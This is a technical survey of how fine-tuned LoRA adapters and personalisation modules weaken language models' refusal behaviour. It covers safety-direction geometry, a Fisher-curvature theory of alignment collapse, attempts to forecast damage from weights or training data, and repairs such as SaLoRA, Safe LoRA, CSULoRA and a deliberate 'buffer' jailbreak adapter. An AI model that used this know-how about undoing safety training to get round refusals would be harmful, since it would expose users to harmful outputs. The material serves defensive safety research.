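A refusal test can take thousands of prompts, and a developer who picks the wrong benchmark may still miss the damage, as happened with preventative steering. It would be easier to inspect a module's weights and forecast the damage without running the model. The argument that this can work has three steps:

1. Refusals depend on a few directions in the model's weights.
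2. An engineer can measure how much of a module's weight change lies along those directions.
3. The larger this overlap, the more safety the model loses.

Ma and colleagues based their overlap signal on this argument, but the signal missed dangerous modules made with a different recipe. Either they used the wrong directions, or one of the argument's steps is false.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

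*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different refusal examples change a model's weights in almost the same direction, so a model can learn most of what a whole safety dataset would teach from one general example.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that a rank-one adapter was enough to teach refusals to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The adapter made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and they kept more of their skill at maths and code. Full fine-tuning on the same refusals changed the weights in many more directions. The stable rank of that change, a rough count of the directions that account for most of it, was about 40 to 100 in most layers.

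A very small change to a model's weights can produce refusals. But many different small changes might have the same effect, and later training might undo refusals by changing weights that the safety training never touched.

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that LoRA puts safety where it hardly interferes with the model's other functions. They trained adapters on 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 18.3 to 0.45 percent, and the MMLU exam score from 54.5 to 53.5 percent. Full fine-tuning on the same data also stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but it cut the MMLU score to 9.3 percent. That is worse than guessing, probably because the model had begun to refuse harmless questions.

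To explain the difference, they used singular value decomposition, which ranks input directions by how strongly a matrix responds to them. They compared the top eight directions of each original weight matrix with the top eight of its safety update and recorded the largest cosine between any two. In the matrices with the most overlap, this cosine was typically below 0.1 for the adapters and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

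A value below 0.1 is close to what chance would give. Among 64 pairs of random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine is typically about 0.04. A LoRA adapter's input directions start out random, which makes adapters look nearly orthogonal to one another and probably explains some of their orthogonality to the original weights. The random start can't explain all of it, because adapters for finance and code overlapped more with the original weights and did more damage to general abilities.

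The original weight matrix responds to thousands of input directions, so an update that avoids the top eight can still interfere with the others. On Mistral-7B, the same refusal training lowered the MMLU score by 3.5 points. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that LoRA stopped being effective when they trained an ordinary instruction-following model. This is hard to reconcile with Mou and colleagues' results on the same kind of model.

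### Harmful and helpful updates share directions

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether harmful updates use different directions from useful ones, which is closer to the question a module developer faces. For five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion weights, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and kept the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems, harmful answers, or a mixture of both, and examined how the weights changed.

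The share of a change that lay inside the subspace did not distinguish harmful training from maths training, and it was about the same for random subspaces of the same size. Ma and colleagues' overlap is the same quantity, though they defined their subspace differently.

The directions did affect behavior. The next table gives results for the mixture of 80 percent maths and 20 percent harmful answers. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5, and the maths score is accuracy on GSM8K.

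| Part of the weight change kept | Qwen2.5-1.5B: maths | Harmfulness | Qwen2.5-7B: maths | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 | 74% | 1.30 |
| Half the directions, at random | 52% | 1.68 | 75% | 1.48 |
| Half the directions, strongest in alignment | 55% | 1.80 | 75% | 1.60 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 | 81% | 1.96 |

In the smaller model, the alignment directions carried more of both the maths skill and the harm than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect along these directions, and that they have no special connection to safety. The larger model fits this conclusion less well, because its alignment directions carried more of the harm than random ones but no more of the maths skill.

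Removing the alignment directions didn't filter out the harm either. It lowered maths scores faster than removing random directions did, and lowered harmfulness at about the same rate.

They also compared the updates with one another. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the main directions of two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions each, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

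which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. The harmful update overlapped more with the maths update than with the alignment change. When they replaced the alignment change with one from training on safe answers alone, the maths update was closer to it than the harmful update was.

These findings and those of Mou and colleagues can both be true. Suppose a layer's original weights respond mainly to input direction 1, while a safety update and a maths update both use direction 2. The safety update is then perpendicular to the original weights, as Mou and colleagues found, and overlaps completely with the maths update, as in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments. The two papers disagree only in their conclusions about whether safety is separate. Comparing the safety update with another update is more relevant to a preference module, which is also a later update.

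The overlap measure ignores sign, so a change that adds safety and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1. A maths update that shares directions with safety training may therefore strengthen safety, weaken it or leave it unchanged. The measure also doesn't separate safety from general question answering. Both versions of the safety change started from a base model, so each includes learning to answer questions, which would naturally overlap with learning to answer maths questions. Maths was the only useful task tested, and a module for tone might behave differently.

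Ponkshe and colleagues extend their conclusion to activations because harmful and harmless prompts produce activations with the same dominant directions. But a single weaker direction could still separate the two kinds of prompt. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) share a dominant direction but can be separated by their second coordinate. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues could be one of these weaker directions.

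A subspace can be useful even if it affects more than safety. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes a method that shrinks the part of an adapter that overlaps with alignment directions, which substantially reduced harmful responses after adversarial fine-tuning. But if useful changes lie along the same directions, a developer can't tell from overlap alone that an adapter will make the model less safe.

### Training that curves toward danger

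In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) accept that safety depends on a few directions, but object that training can start out perpendicular to those directions and still end up moving along them.

They measure safety as the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers on safety prompts, and assume that the starting model $\theta^*$ already gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers. Any small weight change $\Delta$ can then only lower the score, and the first-order term $g^\top\Delta$ disappears. What remains is

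$$\text{safety loss} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)^\top\bigr].$$

$F$ is the Fisher matrix, averaged over safety prompts $x$ and the model's answers $y$. It gives high values to directions where a small step changes those answers a lot.

If $\Delta$ pointed in a random direction, it would probably reduce safety very little. The expected loss from a random step of length $\eta$ in a model with $n$ weights is $\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/2n$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. With a million weights and only one sensitive direction, of curvature 1,000, a step of length 1 along that direction produces a loss of 500, while a random step of the same length produces an average loss of 0.0005.

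Training steps aren't random, though, and their direction changes along the way. Let $g$ now be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. If training follows the gradient continuously for a time $t$, the weights move by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + \dots$$

The first term may be perpendicular to every sensitive direction while the second is not. Springer and colleagues prove that safety must decline if three conditions hold: the Fisher matrix is concentrated in a few directions, the first gradient is nearly perpendicular to them, and the second term pushes into them with at least some strength $\gamma$. The drift into the sensitive directions grows as $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. The loss grows as the square of the drift, or $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

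A model with two weights shows how this happens. Let $x$ be a weight for tone and $y$ a sensitive weight, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-x-xy$. At the start, changing $y$ alone has no effect on this loss, so training moves only $x$. Once $x$ is positive, raising $y$ also reduces the loss. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $t^2/2$. A safety loss of $400y^2$ is then about $100t^4$, which is 0.01 at $t=0.1$ and 0.16 at $t=0.2$.

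The overlap of the first gradient with $y$ was exactly zero, but measuring the overlap after training would have revealed the drift. The theorem therefore undermines forecasts made before training more than checks on a finished module.

### What the quartic law leaves out

The decline that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only under their conditions. The fourth-power growth is a lower bound for early training. If the first gradient overlaps slightly with the sensitive directions, by an amount $\varepsilon$, the bound guarantees nothing until $t$ exceeds about $2\varepsilon/\gamma$. Later in training, higher-order terms dominate. If the overlap is large from the start, the loss grows as $t^2$, so doubling the time only quadruples it.

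The theorem assumes that training follows the gradient smoothly, whereas real training takes finite steps on small batches. It also assumes a perfectly safe starting model, which is unrealistic, though Springer and colleagues say weaker local conditions are enough. They measure the probability of ideal answers, not harm. If the blunt user's module replaced an apologetic refusal with "no", this probability would fall even though the model still refused.

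The law also does not describe adding a finished adapter to a model, because the adapter applies a fixed change $\Delta$ with no training path. At strength $\alpha$, the resulting loss is about $\tfrac12\alpha^2\,\Delta^\top F\Delta$, so doubling the strength multiplies the loss by 4, not 16.

The same local formula has a reassuring consequence for combinations. Because the curvature in $F$ is never negative, the losses $L$ from two modules $a$ and $b$ satisfy

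$$\sqrt{L_{a+b}} \le \sqrt{L_a}+\sqrt{L_b}.$$

Near a point where safety is at its maximum, two modules that each lower the safety score by 0.01 can together lower it by at most 0.04. In the earlier example with the score $s=xy$, two changes that were harmless alone did damage together, but this can't happen near such a maximum. This limit holds only if the changes are small enough for the formula to apply, and full-strength modules may well be too large.

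Springer and colleagues tested parts of this theory experimentally, but not the $t^4$ growth or the strength $\gamma$. They estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. Some of this concentration comes from the sample size, because an estimate from 100 answers can't have more than 100 directions, but the eigenvalues also declined steeply within those directions.

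Second, they fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$ in a compressed form, for each result. A judge model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 on AdvBench:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Chat summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
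| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen for risk | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for the bad advice and the harmful answers than for the harmless data. It did not clearly distinguish the Alpaca examples chosen for risk. Those examples are the closest to a preference module, because they are the only dangerous set with harmless content. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't capture. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so some of its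 success with full fine-tuning may only reflect how far the weights moved.

The table also contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Llama adapters trained on chat summaries or maths problems scored 1.10, almost the same as the original model.

### A refusal signal that no longer wins

A September 2026 study locates the damage more precisely. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that a model fine-tuned on harmless data still represents a request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary Alpaca examples, starting either from the released models or from versions with extra safety training. The table gives Llama's harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI, a static set of harmful requests:

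| Starting model | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples damaged Llama's general knowledge as well as its safety, lowering its MMLU score from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. An adapter trained on a short user history would probably give results closer to those in the LoRA column for 100 examples. The rise at 5,000 examples suggests that a module could become less safe as the user's history grows.

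Guo and colleagues measured, at each layer, how strongly the model's internal state favored a refusing first word over a complying one. In the damaged model, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher, so the model complied.

They then copied the internal state at the last layer from the safe model into the damaged one, at the position where the answer begins. This restored 96.9 percent of the margin in favor of refusing, but it doesn't show where the damage lay. The state after the last layer almost completely determines the first word, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage was. Copying states from earlier layers restored less. This result is more informative, because it suggests that the later layers of the damaged model turned the safe model's state into compliance.

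Measurements of the Fisher matrix also pointed to the end of the network. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, curvature in one of the last layer's matrices rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. Some of the rise for refusals is probably a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause, because the calculation uses the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, which is tiny when the model is nearly certain to refuse and grows when it isn't. Either way, a forecast based on the Fisher matrix before training would use curvatures that training can change tenfold.

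Refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples reduced the harmful-response rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. This is consistent with the model having kept most of what it needed to refuse. Guo and colleagues checked general ability with exam-style tests, which can't detect whether a model now refuses too much. Starting each answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" also helped, lowering one harmful-response rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. But Qi and colleagues found that this method also works on models without safety training, so its success is weak evidence that the original safety training survived.

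The account may apply only to harmless training data. *RefusalGuard* reports that after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, harmful requests activated the refusal directions themselves less and less.

If the routing account is right, a module can stop a model from refusing harmful requests even though the model's activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. A developer who checks only for that distinction would then miss the problem.

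### Classifying adapters by their shape

An engineer could also train a classifier on adapters whose behavior is already known, without relying on theory. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried this with 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten were healthy, trained by ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Fourteen were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight of these adapters learned to prefer harmful answers and six learned to prefer unhelpful ones. Another ten were converted from steering vectors, and four were left over from an earlier trial.

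For each layer, Paul computed the size of the weight change, how evenly it was spread over directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of the average healthy adapter. A simple classifier used these numbers to separate healthy adapters from unhealthy ones. It made no mistakes on 11 test adapters, for an AUC of 1.00. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen unhealthy adapter higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5.

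This perfect score is weak evidence that the classifier detects danger. The healthy adapters and the DPO adapters were trained with different methods, so the classifier may have learned to detect DPO instead. If so, it might flag a harmless preference module trained with DPO.

A fairer comparison is between the two kinds of DPO adapter, where the AUC was also 1.00. But that test had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would give an AUC of 1.00 one time in ten. The adapters within each kind also shared a random seed and differed mainly in how long they had trained, so those in the test set were closely related to those in the training set.

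The classifier failed on adapters made from steering vectors, rating every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter (an AUC of 0.00). But these adapters produced only repetitive gibberish, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would rate a working adapter from another training method. Llama Guard, the safety judge, wrongly marked 99.4 percent of their output as unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 answers.

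Paul found a rank correlation of 0.72 across 24 adapters between the classifier's score and the rate of harmful responses on HEx-PHI. Nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the healthy adapters and the rest. The adapters trained to prefer harmful answers had an average harmful-response rate of 26.6 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for the healthy ones. The adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored near 1, but their rate was only 15.3 percent. A preference module could similarly get a high score because it is unusual, without being very dangerous.

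Among the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, ranking by the size of the weight change almost perfectly matched ranking by harmful-response rate. This helps only if one already knows what an adapter learned, because size mainly reflects how long the adapter was trained.

### Forecasting from the training data

Whoever trains a preference module also has its training examples, which may be easier to interpret than its weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers picked 100 harmless examples whose gradients pointed toward those of harmful examples and away from those of safe ones. Fine-tuning on them raised the harmful-response rate above 70 percent, compared with 13 percent for 100 random examples. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the loss of safety from training on the whole Alpaca dataset.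 While Llama-2 trained on it, the direction that improved the model's answers was positively aligned with the direction that made it less safe.

A developer could therefore screen a user's history for risky examples, but finding none wouldn't guarantee a safe module. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, the harmful-response rates were still 53 to 55 percent, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random examples. A second way of choosing low-conflict examples gave rates of 62 to 71 percent, and for one starting model the rate was higher than with random examples. All these runs used full fine-tuning, which may have changed the models enough to stop them refusing harmful requests, whatever the data.

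In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested another predictor, the similarity between the new data and the data used for safety training. They built their own chat models from Llama-2 because companies rarely publish their safety data. For each later task, they trained one version of the model on the safety examples most similar to that task and another on the least similar. They measured similarity as the cosine between a model's internal representations of two examples.

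Models trained on the similar safety data usually lost more safety. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model gave harmful responses 44.7 percent of the time with the 5,000 most similar safety examples and 39.7 percent with the 5,000 least similar. This difference of about 15 prompts out of 300 could be due to chance, though most of the other comparisons also showed more harmful responses with the similar data. For the 13B model fine-tuned on chat summaries, the rates were 80.3 percent with the similar data and 70.0 percent with the dissimilar data. But the 13B models with similar safety data were already about 6 points less safe, on average, before this fine-tuning.

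The amount of safety data seems to matter at least as much. The 7B model trained on all 7,700 safety examples had a rate of 32.3 percent after fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower than with either set of 5,000 examples.

Hsiung and colleagues propose that a company keep several safety-trained models and fine-tune the one whose safety data is least similar to the customer's data. A service with one shared model can't do this. It could use similarity to decide which users' modules to test first, but the experiment doesn't directly support that, because they varied the safety data for a given task and not the users' data for a given model.

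Their preliminary experiment may be more relevant to preferences. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by the model's internal representations and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from a cluster of requests for lists. This damaged safety more than training on the 100 examples most similar to harmful ones. The list format alone may change how answers begin, as with the JSON steering vector. Screening only for dangerous subject matter would not flag the history of a user who likes lists.

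## Correcting an adapter so that refusals survive

If a developer can't reliably tell from weights or training data which adapters are dangerous, they can apply the same repair to all of them. SaRFT, for instance, limited what role-play models learned from risky examples. The repairs below change an adapter's training, edit its finished weights, or average it with something safer.

Researchers have tested these repairs on adapters for maths, summaries, medical questions and general instructions, not on real users' preferences. Many of the tests also add deliberately harmful examples to the training data, to imitate a customer trying to break the model. The repair that best handles such an attack may not be the best for the blunt user, whose history contains nothing harmful.

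### A filter built into the adapter

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, stop an adapter from adding anything in the directions that a layer's outputs mostly take when the model refuses. The method has five steps:

1. Run about 300 harmful prompts, each with a safe response, through the original model and record every layer's outputs, $WX_h$, where $X_h$ holds the layer's inputs.
2. Find the 32 directions that account for most of these outputs and make them the columns of $U$. The "safety module" is $C = I - UU^\top$, which deletes whatever lies along those directions.
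3. Choose starting values for the adapter. If $W = P\Sigma Q^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the weights, and $U_t$ holds the main directions of the layer's outputs on the user's own examples, then
$$B_0 = U_tU_t^\top P_r\Sigma_r^{1/2}, \qquad A_0 = \Sigma_r^{1/2}Q_r^\top,$$
where the subscript $r$ means keeping only the $r$ largest components.
4. Subtract the starting adapter from the frozen weights, so that the model begins unchanged, and train $A$ and $B$ in
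$$h = (W - CB_0A_0)\,x + CBA\,x.$$
5. Multiply $C$ into $B$ and save the result together with the starting values, which makes the file twice the size of an ordinary adapter.

Because $U^\top C = 0$, the adapter can't add anything along the protected directions, whatever it learns. But this guarantee covers only the adapter's own contribution to one layer. The next layer receives a changed input, and its frozen weights can turn that change into a shift along its own protected directions.

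The special starting values matter because the filter makes training harder. Without them, SaLoRA did worse on the user's task than an ordinary adapter.

Li, Si and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Alpaca, which is harmless, and sent them harmful requests from AdvBench. These are the harmful-response rates with rank-16 adapters:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary adapter | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
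| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% |

The prompts used to build the filter also came from AdvBench, so it might work best on requests of that kind. Results on a second set, JailbreakBench, are somewhat reassuring, since the rate on Llama-2-7B was 37 percent with an ordinary adapter and 3 to 5 percent with most SaLoRA settings. The jailbreak test used a fixed string optimized on other models, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work against someone attacking the repaired model itself.

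The correction did little harm to performance on the user's task. With Llama-2-7B, the corrected adapter averaged 62.9 percent accuracy on eight tests of common sense, compared with 59.2 percent for an ordinary adapter. More than half of that lead came from one test, HellaSwag, which accounted for the entire lead at rank 32. Preparing the filter took about seven minutes, on top of three hours of training.

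Li, Si and colleagues attribute the original damage to a change in how the model represents harmful requests. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the original model's activations fell by more than 10 percent after ordinary LoRA training. Guo and colleagues argue that the damaged model still represents harmful requests as harmful. Both could be right, because the old classifier will fail if the model still represents harmfulness but does so differently.

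If every user's SaLoRA adapter has the same $C$, the sum of two adapters also stays out of the protected directions. This was not true of the corrected steering vectors from CAST, because each had a separate direction removed. However, the SaLoRA experiments used one adapter at a time, and two filtered adapters could still interact through later layers.

### A temporary jailbreak

In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) deliberately break the model's safety training while the user's adapter trains, then restore it. This resembles preventative steering, except that an adapter, rather than a vector, supplies the unwanted behavior.

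1. Before any user arrives, train a *buffer adapter*, $\theta_B$, on 5,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, so that the model complies.
2. With the buffer attached and frozen, train a *safety adapter*, $W_R$, on 2,500 harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 harmless ones with helpful answers.
3. For each user, attach the buffer again and train only her adapter, $\theta_U$, to minimize
$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, \theta, \theta_B, \theta_U)$$
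over her own examples.
4. Remove the buffer. Write the user's weight change as $W_U = B_UA_U$ and split $B_U$ into $QT$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $T$ is triangular. This is a QR decomposition, and $Q$ gives the output directions that her adapter uses.
5. Weaken the part of the safety adapter that lies along those directions, then average the two adapters:
$$\tilde W_R = (I - \alpha QQ^\top)\,W_R, \qquad W_{\text{final}} = W_{\text{base}} + \tfrac12\bigl(W_U + \tilde W_R\bigr).$$

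They set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so the merge removes only a tenth of the overlapping part.

The buffer reduces the gradient that trains the user's adapter. If the model gives the next token in an example a probability $p$, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose a safety-trained model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.02, and the buffer raises it to 0.95. Then $1-p$ falls from 0.98 to 0.05, so the adapter learns little from that token.

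This explanation fits harmful examples better than harmless ones, but Ham and colleagues found that, on maths problems, the buffer also reduced the part of the gradient that pointed against safety. They measured this before the user's training began, and later training steps could still curve toward sensitive directions.

User adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained on 1,000 examples, either all harmless maths problems or a mixture containing one-tenth harmful requests with harmful answers. The original model gave harmful answers to 19.2 percent of test requests and solved 62.8 percent of maths problems.

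| Method | Harmless data: harmful responses | Harmless data: maths | A tenth harmful: harmful responses | A tenth harmful: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.6% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 68.4% |
| Buffer only | 17.8% | 75.1% | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Safety adapter, plain merge | 3.8% | 68.9% | 9.6% | 67.3% |
| Safety adapter, QR merge | 8.5% | 75.5% | 21.8% | 56.6% |
| Buffer and safety adapter, plain merge | 4.3% | 74.1% | 4.7% | 74.0% |
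| Buffer and safety adapter, QR merge | 8.9% | 76.4% | 8.4% | 77.5% |

The buffer was essential with harmful data, but with harmless data it made almost no difference once the QR merge had added the safety adapter (8.5 percent without the buffer and 8.9 percent with it). A service that trusts its users' data might therefore skip the buffer.

Mixing 100 safety examples into the 1,000 maths problems was an even simpler remedy, and it was about as safe when the user's data was harmless. The harmful-response rate was 7.9 percent, though maths accuracy was only 70.4 percent. When a tenth of the user's data was harmful, the harmful-response rate rose to 19.6 percent.

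It isn't clear that the QR step caused the better maths scores. Removing a tenth of the overlap changed the results about as much as removing all of it, which would be odd if the overlap was the problem. Ham and colleagues describe the plain merge as adding the safety adapter "directly". If they didn't halve the two adapters in that merge, the halving in the QR version could explain much of the difference.

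Halving could also cost a preference more than it cost maths, because the original model could already solve most of the problems.

Ham and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which most of the studies here did not. In two attacks where another language model keeps rewriting the request, the repaired model gave harmful answers 27 and 20 percent of the time, compared with 68 and 53 percent after ordinary training. The repair helps, but static tests made the repaired model look safer than it was. Ham and colleagues don't give the original model's rates under the same attacks, so some of the remaining weakness may have been there from the start.

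Preparing the two shared adapters took half an hour, and each user's training took no longer than usual. The provider must keep the buffer adapter secure, because anyone who stole it could use it to jailbreak the model.

### Projecting a finished adapter

A developer who receives an adapter that someone else has trained can only edit it. The best-known method is from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*. For each layer, they subtract the weights of the base model from those of the aligned chat model:

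$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

They assume that changes along the directions in $V$ are compatible with safety and that the danger comes from changes outside them. The projection onto those directions is

$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

The method replaces an adapter's change to a layer, $\Delta W$, with its projection $\hat C\Delta W$ if the cosine between the two is below a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it leaves the layer alone. It requires no training or harmful prompts, but it requires the base model, which companies don't always publish.

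With the exact formula, the projection changes nothing if $V$ is a square, invertible matrix, as the difference between two trained matrices usually is, because $\hat C$ is then the identity. Hsu and colleagues still report good results with this formula, so their $V$ may have lacked full rank, or the computation may have been imprecise.

In practice the method uses a faster formula, $C = VV^\top/\|V\|$, which isn't a projection. Doubling $V$ doubles $C$, whereas a true projection depends only on the directions that $V$ spans. When $V$ is small, multiplying by $C$ can shrink the adapter almost to zero.

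The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. An answer counted as harmful if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases, so a blunt refusal that used none of them would count as harmful. The original model's rate of harmful answers was 3.0 percent.

| Training data | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA | Task score, ordinary | Task score, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
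| Chat summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| Chat summaries only | 9.7% | 3.9% | 49.6 | 51.0 |
| Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 | 5.62 |

The task score for summaries is ROUGE-1, and for the other two datasets it is a judge's mark out of ten for general conversation.

Projecting every layer of the adapter trained only on harmful examples produced a model that matched the original in harmful responses and nearly matched it in conversation (6.34 and 6.31), as one would expect if the projection had erased the adapter. That result is fine for a malicious adapter, but a preference adapter would be useless if it were erased. When only seven layers (about 11 percent) of the adapter trained on summaries were projected, the model kept its new skill.

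Later tests by other researchers were less favorable. Li, Si and colleagues found that Safe LoRA lowered the rate only from 23.7 to 15.7 percent on Llama-2-7B after Alpaca training. Ham and colleagues measured a fall from 33 to 20 percent with harmless maths data. The results seem to depend heavily on the threshold, which a developer must set separately for each model. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method might get around it.

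### Shrinking the suspicious parts

*CSULoRA* also starts from $V$, but it keeps the part of an adapter that lies within the alignment directions and shrinks the rest rather than deleting it. $P_L$ projects onto the main output directions of $V$, and $P_R$ projects onto its main input directions. Together they split the adapter's change $\Delta W$ into four blocks. $P_L\,\Delta W P_R$ is aligned on both the output and input sides, two blocks are aligned on only one side, and the fourth is aligned on neither.

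Each block $\Delta W_b$ other than the fully aligned one gets a penalty $\lambda_b$. The corrected block is the $X$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|X - \Delta W_b\|^2 + \tfrac12\lambda_b\|X\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $X = \Delta W_b/(1+\lambda_b)$. The penalty $\lambda_b$ is the block's squared size divided by the sum of the fully aligned block's squared size and 5 percent of the whole change's squared size, so blocks that are large compared with the aligned block shrink most. An adapter lying entirely in one unaligned block would have $\lambda = 20$ and keep less than 5 percent of its size.

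A two-dimensional example shows what each kind of repair gives up. Suppose an adapter's change is (3, 4), where the first coordinate lies along the estimated safety direction and the second is perpendicular to it. For CSULoRA, the reference value is 9 + 0.05 × 25 = 10.25, so $\lambda$ is 16/10.25 = 1.56, and the second coordinate shrinks to 4/2.56 = 1.56. The last two columns show how much of the preference and how much of the damage to refusals remains, depending on which coordinate carries which:

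| Choice | Result | First coordinate is the preference, second is the damage | First coordinate is the damage, second is the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the adapter alone | (3, 4) | preference 100%, damage 100% | preference 100%, damage 100% |
| Keep only the part along the safety direction | (3, 0) | preference 100%, damage 0% | preference 0%, damage 100% |
| Remove the part along the safety direction | (0, 4) | preference 0%, damage 100% | preference 100%, damage 0% |
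| Shrink as in CSULoRA | (3, 1.56) | preference 100%, damage 39% | preference 39%, damage 100% |
| Halve the whole adapter | (1.5, 2) | preference 50%, damage 50% | preference 50%, damage 50% |

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA assume the first arrangement. SaLoRA and SubSafe-Merge assume the second, because they remove the part of the update that lies along their safety directions. All four can be right only because they estimate the directions differently. $V$ also measures more than safety, since it includes learning to follow instructions, and the CSULoRA paper warns that the directions may be noisy or entangled with other learning.

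The bigger weakness is that Safe LoRA's test, like Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap measure, ignores sign. The inner product behind its cosine is

$$\langle \Delta W,\; VV^\top \Delta W\rangle = \|V^\top \Delta W\|^2,$$

which is never negative. An adapter that exactly reversed the alignment training would be $-V$, which lies entirely within the supposedly safe directions. A true projection would leave it unchanged, and CSULoRA would keep nearly all of it.

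CSULoRA nevertheless did well in its own tests, which used 19,000 harmless examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. An ordinary adapter raised the rate of harmful responses on AdvBench from 2.7 to 60.6 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and from 2.5 to 48.9 percent for Gemma-3-4B. CSULoRA lowered these rates to 1.7 and 1.4 percent. In instruction following, it kept 60 percent of the ordinary adapter's gain on Llama and scored slightly higher than the ordinary adapter on Gemma.

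In the same tests, Safe LoRA worked on Gemma (4.0 percent) but not on Llama (62.1 percent). SaLoRA, with a filter built from only 64 safety examples, gave 40.6 percent on Llama and 54.6 percent on Gemma, where it did worse than no repair.

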